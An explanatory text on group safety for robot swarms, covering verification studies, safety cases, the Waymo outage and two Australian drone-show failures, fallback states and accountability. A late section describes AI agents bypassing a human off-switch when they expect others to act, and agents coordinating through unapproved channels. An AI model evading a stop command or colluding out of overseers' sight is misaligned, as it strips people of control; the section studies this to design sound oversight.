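Few projects have used several of these methods on the same swarm. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes one that did, with five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom 3.7 m square. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and at most one may be in the amber zone around it.

The team ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten detailed ones with realistic physics, and five trials with real robots, each 200 seconds long. It also built models from the simulation data and ran a model checker on them. All the methods showed that the swarm broke the limit, but their results differed on how badly.

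| Average time per 200-second run | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The robots violated the collective part of the limit, at most one robot in the amber zone, four times as much in reality as in simulation, which was the largest relative gap. Some of the gap may be chance, because there were so few runs and the robots wander at random. Abeywickrama and colleagues also point to small inaccuracies in the simulation that add up over a run. The real figures are uncertain too, because the cameras sometimes lost sight of robots under the items they carried, once for 22.8 seconds.

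The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model checker used averages of the simulation results. It was therefore not an independent check, and it could miss rare events hidden by the averaging. The evidence was still enough to reject this design, since finding a breach takes far less evidence than ruling one out. Even if none of the five real trials had breached the limit, they would have supported only the claim that fewer than about 45 per cent of runs would breach it.

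A second requirement was that fewer than 10 per cent of the robots stand still for more than ten seconds outside the delivery area. With five robots, this allows none to stand still that long, but with 200 it would allow 19, which could be enough to block the exit. An operator who scales up a swarm therefore has to check whether a percentage limit still prevents the harm.

### Who checks the group

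Engineers can organise all this evidence in a safety case, a document that links each claim about safety to the evidence for it. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, describe how to build one for a swarm in six stages:

1. Define the swarm's task, surroundings and hazards.
2. Turn the hazards into measurable requirements.
3. Decide what data and test conditions are needed.
4. Design the robots' behaviour and test it.
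5. Verify it against the requirements.
6. Integrate it into real robots and test them where they will work.

A failure at any stage sends the team back to an earlier one. The requirements apply to the swarm as well as to single robots, and they cover operation with faults. In the cloakroom, for example, robots must come within 2 m of a person fewer than ten times in total per 1,000 seconds, or 20 times if some are faulty. Fewer than five robots may request help from trained staff at once.

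Some of the sample requirements would be very hard to test. One allows serious collisions to rise by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose communication. To detect such a small increase, a team would have to observe millions of collisions with and without the fault. Another requirement limits the swarm to less than one serious collision a day, so observing that many would take over 10,000 years of operation. A limit on the number of collisions during the fault would be easier to check.

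*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) proposes a routine list of questions for swarms that are leaving the laboratory. The questions cover the safety of the public, the environment and the robots. A checklist can help a team notice a hazard it has overlooked, but the team still needs tests or proofs to show that its answers are correct.

Official standards mostly concern single machines. The AERoS paper lists the main ISO standards for service and industrial robots and finds that they do not cover swarm-level safety. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, has one part for robots and another for the applications and work cells that use them, but it isn't a standard for swarms either.

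Drone regulators come closer to checking the group, because they regulate operations as well as aircraft. In the United States, under Part 107, the rule for small drones, a pilot needs a waiver to fly several at once and must show that the proposed operation is safe to get one. The proposed Part 108 would cap fleet size for operators who fly under a permit. In the European Union, operators planning riskier flights generally have to assess the risk of the whole operation and get authorisation from a national authority. These procedures give someone outside the company a reason to ask about the group, but an approval doesn't prove that a particular collective limit holds.

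In a warehouse, this job usually falls to the operator or the company that installs the system. If three manufacturers supply robots for one charging circuit, each can certify its own robots' power draw, but none knows the circuit's rating or how many robots the others have supplied. The operator should therefore make one person responsible for the group's safety case. That person needs the authority to hold back new robots and software updates, because either can invalidate the evidence for the whole group.

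## Supervising a group and stopping it safely

Even a well-tested group will sometimes meet a situation its tests did not cover, and it then has to stop or carry on in a safer way. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road.

### Why the robotaxis stopped

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. A car may also request confirmation from a person before it crosses, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that this person sends a signal about the safest action but doesn't drive the car, which then usually proceeds.

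During the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But the outage left many cars uncertain at about the same time, and their requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars stood in already crowded streets while they waited. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Each request made sense, because a car that is uncertain at a junction is safer standing still for a few seconds.

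Before Waymo published its explanation, experts told Axios they suspected the power cut had interrupted the cellular link between the cars and the remote staff. The outage also affected cellular networks, so lost connections and a backlog may both have occurred. They need different remedies, because extra staff can clear a backlog but can't help a car that has no signal.

Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. San Francisco's mayor said he had called the company's chief executive after hearing that cars were blocking emergency vehicles. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the cause looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

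### A help desk sized for separate requests

Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, staff or minutes waited, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every two hours, at unrelated times, and an answer takes 36 seconds on average. Ten workers would receive 500 requests an hour and could answer 1,000. By the standard formula for such queues, only about 4 per cent of requests would have to wait, and those would wait seven seconds on average.

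Now suppose the lights go out, and each moving car needs an answer every ten minutes. At first, the desk receives 6,000 requests an hour but can answer only 1,000. After ten minutes, about 530 cars are standing still. Standing cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the moving cars make only 1,000 requests an hour. At that point, 167 cars are moving and 833 are standing, and each standing car waits about 50 minutes for an answer.

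Doubling the staff would still leave 667 cars standing. Reducing the number of requests would help more. Waymo is now sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. The operator can also take cars off the road. With 150 cars still in service, the desk would receive 900 requests an hour and could keep up.

In this example, a new request made half a minute into the outage would wait about two minutes. An alarm on waiting time would therefore warn the operator long before anyone called about blocked streets.

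### A fallback needs its own limit

A robotaxi's fallback state is to stop, which is usually safe for one car. When hundreds stop together, they can block a fire engine. A designer who sets a fallback state for each member of a group therefore also has to limit how many may be in it at once, and where. For robotaxis, the limit might be "at most two cars stopped in the traffic lanes of any block, and none on a route that fire engines use".

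To check such a limit, the designer has to assume that a single event sends every member it can reach into the fallback state. If 60 cars may be in a district that has 20 free parking spaces, the designer has to plan what the other 40 will do.

A fallback also fails if it depends on whatever has just broken. A car that waits for advice by radio can't get it when the radio is down. After a single drone hit a hotel window beside Sydney's Darling Harbour, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that electromagnetic interference had disabled the drone's compass, which also disabled its automatic return to the launch point.

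### Two drone shows over water

On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 of them ended up in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), reconstructs what happened almost second by second.

The drones flew about 1.5 m apart and had no sensors for avoiding each other. They stayed apart only because each followed a timed route accurately. The wind exceeded the manufacturer's limit of 8 m/s shortly after launch. The control station had recorded errors for 123 drones by the time the swarm automatically moved off towards the show area. Within 40 seconds, the wind there reached 18.5 m/s. Drones fell from the upper layers of the formation into the lower ones and collided.

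The drones had several fallback states, and each had a weakness in these conditions:

- Holding position, which the pilot ordered for the whole swarm, took more thrust than the motors had in that wind. Most of the drones sank into the harbour while trying to stay in place.
- Returning to the launch point was suitable for only a few drones at a time. If the whole swarm had returned at once, many would probably have collided.
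- Landing meant going straight down, which over a harbour meant into the water.
- A drone that crossed the outer boundary turned back automatically, and its motors shut down if it stayed outside. At least 11 drones crossed it.

A smaller failure followed in Sydney on 25 May 2026, when 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a show at the Vivid Sydney festival. The operator, SkyMagic, told SBS News that an unforeseen change in radio frequency had made some drones' positions less accurate, and that these drones then began fail-safe landings. According to The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026), 83 fell into the harbour and six came down on the ground or on structures, including a bridge. No injuries were reported. The ATSB (2026) has not finished its investigation, so the radio explanation is still only the operator's account.

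| | Melbourne, 2023 | Sydney, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drones flying | 500 | About 1,000 |
| Drones lost | 427 (85%) | 89 (9%) |
| Cause | Wind at more than twice the drones' limit | Radio interference, according to the operator |
| Fallback states | Holding, returning and landing | Landing |
| What changed | Two approved pilots at every show, wind tests with single drones, set points for deciding whether to go on | Fireworks replaced the remaining drone shows |

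The last entry comes from *Earth-Bound* (Nelson, 2026). The wind in Melbourne affected the whole swarm, so the two loss rates don't show that Sydney's fallback was better.

Landing in the water destroys drones but can protect people, as long as nobody is underneath. Whether anyone is underneath depends on the exclusion zone, the area that the operator keeps clear. In Sydney, a festival spokesperson said no drone was known to have landed outside the zone. In Melbourne, the zone should have been at least 70 m wide, but the ATSB estimates that a public jetty was 47 to 54 m away. In the wind that the drones met, the zone would have needed to be more than 100 m wide.

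### Choosing between fallback states

| Fallback state | When it works for a whole group | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping in place | Members can stay where they are without blocking others | Blocked roads and exits, or aircraft that run out of power |
| Landing or parking nearby | There is a separate clear space for each member | Two members choose the same space |
| Returning in waves | The last wave has enough energy to wait | Collisions, if the waves overlap |
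| Continuing with reduced powers | Members can still work safely without whatever failed | Harm continues, though more slowly |

Stopping in place is the simplest option for ground robots, provided the places where they may stop are already clear of fire lanes and doors. For aircraft, it only delays the need to land.

Landing is harder to plan. In *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts point out that an aircraft can't pull over to the side of the road. It has to find possible landing places, choose the one with the least risk, and reach it, perhaps with a fault or in bad weather. In a group, several drones may also choose the same place, such as the nearest empty roof. The operator can avoid this by reserving a landing place for each drone before take-off, as traffic services reserve airspace.

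Drones that return in waves need enough battery for the last wave to land. The Melbourne drones could hover for about 26 minutes. Suppose they return in waves of 50, one minute apart, and the pilot ends the show five minutes after take-off. The last of 500 drones would land after 15 minutes in the air, and the last of 1,000 after 25 minutes, which would leave almost no margin even in calm weather.

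Continuing with reduced powers suits members that would cause harm by stopping. A robotaxi could refuse new passengers and cross dark junctions at walking pace until it reached a parking space. A software agent that stops halfway through a transfer may leave money taken from one account but not added to the other. Its operator could withdraw its permission to start new transfers and let it finish or reverse the current one. If the agent may be at fault, a separate program should finish or reverse the transfer instead.

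Interruptions cause another problem for groups trained by reinforcement learning. The training program estimates how good a situation is partly from its estimate for the situation that follows. Lin, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when a new instruction arrives during a longer action, the estimate for the old task wrongly absorbs part of the value of the new one. For example, if two robots are carrying a crate when the order to stop arrives, what they learn about carrying gets mixed with what they learn about stopping. Lin and colleagues propose a correction to the training. An operator should also test the stop command at awkward moments, such as when the crate is in the air.

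### What one person can supervise

A person can supervise a group by approving individual actions, setting boundaries beforehand, or halting the whole group. The number of members one person can manage differs greatly between these methods.

Each member that needs approvals takes up some of the supervisor's time. If n members each need r decisions an hour and each decision takes s seconds, the supervisor is busy for a fraction nrs/3600 of the time. Ten drones that each need 12 decisions an hour, at 20 seconds per decision, keep the supervisor busy 67 per cent of the time. Fifteen drones take up all of the supervisor's time, and any further request lengthens the queue. If the requests all arrive at once, as they did in San Francisco, even ten drones are too many. Approval therefore works best for rare actions that are hard to undo.

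Setting boundaries takes about the same effort for five members as for 500. One pilot could launch the Melbourne swarm because the routes, the outer boundary and the fallback states were already in the drones' software. But the operator's manual also required a copilot, plus one ground crew member for every 100 drones, which made a team of seven for 500 drones.

The Melbourne report also shows how little attention a supervisor may have left for the boundaries. In the last half hour before launch, the pilot spent 18 minutes moving the show's flight path away from a boat's mast, which would have taken a pilot who knew the software about five minutes. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured wind of 7 m/s on the ground. The pilot said it was probably stronger higher up, but the crew took no more readings.

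There was also pressure to launch. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, the client was waiting, and two of the operator's senior executives had come to watch. The copilot, who was also the company's chief pilot, said conditions were suitable. The ATSB concluded that workload and pressure contributed to the decision to launch.

This kind of pressure has less effect on a limit that a program enforces. The control station displayed the wind speed, but it gave no alarm when the wind passed 8 m/s, and neither pilot knew about the display. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an alarm. The manufacturer could also make the swarm stay over the launch site whenever the wind is too strong or more than, say, 5 per cent of the drones are out of position. In Melbourne, this would have stopped the swarm before it moved over the harbour. The drones would then have had to land,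 lowest layer first, because they could not hold their positions for long.

A single command should halt the whole group unless the supervisor chooses otherwise. The Melbourne pilot's first order to hold position had no effect because the pilot had not selected any drones. A second order five seconds later reached every drone that was still connected, but by then more than half were reporting errors.

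Dealing with the drones one at a time was not realistic. At five seconds each, 400 drones would take 33 minutes, which is longer than their batteries last.

A command can't reach a member that has lost contact, and the Melbourne control station lost contact with almost 400 drones in 20 seconds. Leases like those on the charging circuit solve this, because a member enters its fallback state when its lease runs out, without needing a command. But if the transmitter fails, every lease runs out at about the same time, so the limit on the fallback state has to allow for the whole group entering it together.

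### Agents that accept a stop alone but not together

A stop command may also fail because software agents choose to ignore it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a single agent would rather let a person decide whether it should act. The agent doesn't know how valuable its planned action is. Waiting lets the person block the action if it would do harm, so an agent that is unsure enough expects a better result from waiting.

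Agrawal and colleagues calculate how unsure it has to be. Let μ be the value that the agent expects from its action and σ the standard deviation of its estimate, which follows a normal distribution. Let β measure how often the person makes mistakes, with values near zero for someone who almost always chooses correctly. The agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching itself off exactly when

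|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits as long as μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. A more confident agent, or one that trusts the person less, is more likely to go ahead.

For a group, they use the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no member can do better by changing only its own. A group accepts correction if two conditions hold. Everyone waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, and in every Nash equilibrium each member must do at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. (They consider only equilibria in which members don't choose at random.)

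An earlier version of the paper gives a simple example of a group that fails. Two countries each have an AI system that defends against cyberattacks, and both systems detect the same threat. The table shows the results for one system, and the other's are the mirror image.

| This system's choice | The other acts | The other waits | The other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for approval | 2 | 6 | 5 |
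| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each system prefers to wait when the other is off, because it gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting. An inspector who tests them separately would therefore find that both accept correction. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither gains by changing. But if each expects the other to act, each does better by acting too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. Both acting is also an equilibrium, so the group fails the second condition. Agrawal and colleagues present this as an illustration because it doesn't fit the formal model they use for their proofs.

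In the formal model, an agent's decision to wait depends on how much its action adds when the other agent also acts. If the two actions are worth u₁ and u₂ alone and f together, the first agent's action adds f − u₂, and that agent waits only if this amount passes the same test that μ and σ had to pass. If the values add up, f − u₂ equals u₁, so the other agent makes no difference.

A small bonus for acting together can change that. Suppose σ and β are 1, each agent expects 0.4 from its own action, and the two actions together bring an extra 0.15. Each agent waits if the other does not act, because 0.4 is below 0.5. If the other acts, the agent expects its own action to add 0.55, so it acts too. The same test explains the two advertising agents described at the start. With the other campaign running, the first agent expects its own to add 0.384. It would wait only if that figure were 0.16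 or less, so it does not wait.

A promise between agents can sometimes solve the problem. Each cyber-defence system would wait if it could be sure that the other would too. A promise would not stop the first advertising agent, which does better by acting even if the other waits. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) shows that designers can make agents accept correction in some special cases by choosing the agents' beliefs about the situation and the person in charge.

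The agents in the model don't communicate, all choose at the same time, and never update their beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues say that changing these assumptions could make the problem better or worse.

Because "acting" in the model means bypassing the person's switch, an operator can take away that option by putting the switch in a component that the agents can't control, such as the gateway that holds their passwords. Anderson describes recent incidents in which agents coordinated through channels that nobody had approved, so the operator should also check that the gateway is the agents' only outside connection.

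### Who answers for a swarm

When a group causes harm, the person who started it may have had little control over what it did next. The pilot in command was responsible for the safe operation of the Melbourne show, but the ATSB also found weaknesses in the operator's training and procedures and in the manufacturer's software. It made recommendations to both companies. Its findings do not assign blame or legal liability, which a court or regulator would have to decide.

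The question of responsibility is more serious in war. A report from the École de guerre économique, a French business school, explains that a robot can't be criminally responsible because it isn't a legal person. Responsibility has to fall on the state, the soldier, the manufacturer or whoever certified the weapon.

*Du drone à l'essaim* (Cuer, November 2026) examines how the law of armed conflict applies to swarms. It treats a swarm as both a means of warfare (the weapon itself) and a method (how a force uses it). The distinction matters for the safety of groups because states that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon or method would be unlawful. A review of one drone could miss unlawful effects that arise only when many drones act together, so the state has to review the swarm as well.

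Responsibility is easier to assign when people direct the attack. Cuer opens with a reconstruction of a June 2025 operation in which Ukrainian operators in a distant bunker coordinated about 20 drones as they attacked bombers at a Russian air base. Those operators and their commanders made decisions that a court could examine.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine. The drones' maker says that people chose the area and AI identified the targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law doesn't cover attacks like this because it governs human decisions, and that new rules must cover more than what any individual intended.

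One reply is that people still decided whether, when and where to launch the swarm and set its boundaries, so they can answer for those boundaries. This argument works if they could foresee what the swarm would do inside the area. It is much weaker if nobody had tested or could have predicted the drones' combined behaviour, because criminal responsibility usually depends on what a person knew or intended. A commander who launches a swarm without evidence of how it behaves as a group may still have been reckless, but recklessness is harder to prove than an order to attack a particular target.

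States are unlikely to settle this soon. The International Committee of the Red Cross called for binding rules on autonomous weapons much earlier, but according to *Qui décide de tuer quand une arme devient autonome ?* (Olivier, 2026), any agreement will now have to wait until 2028.
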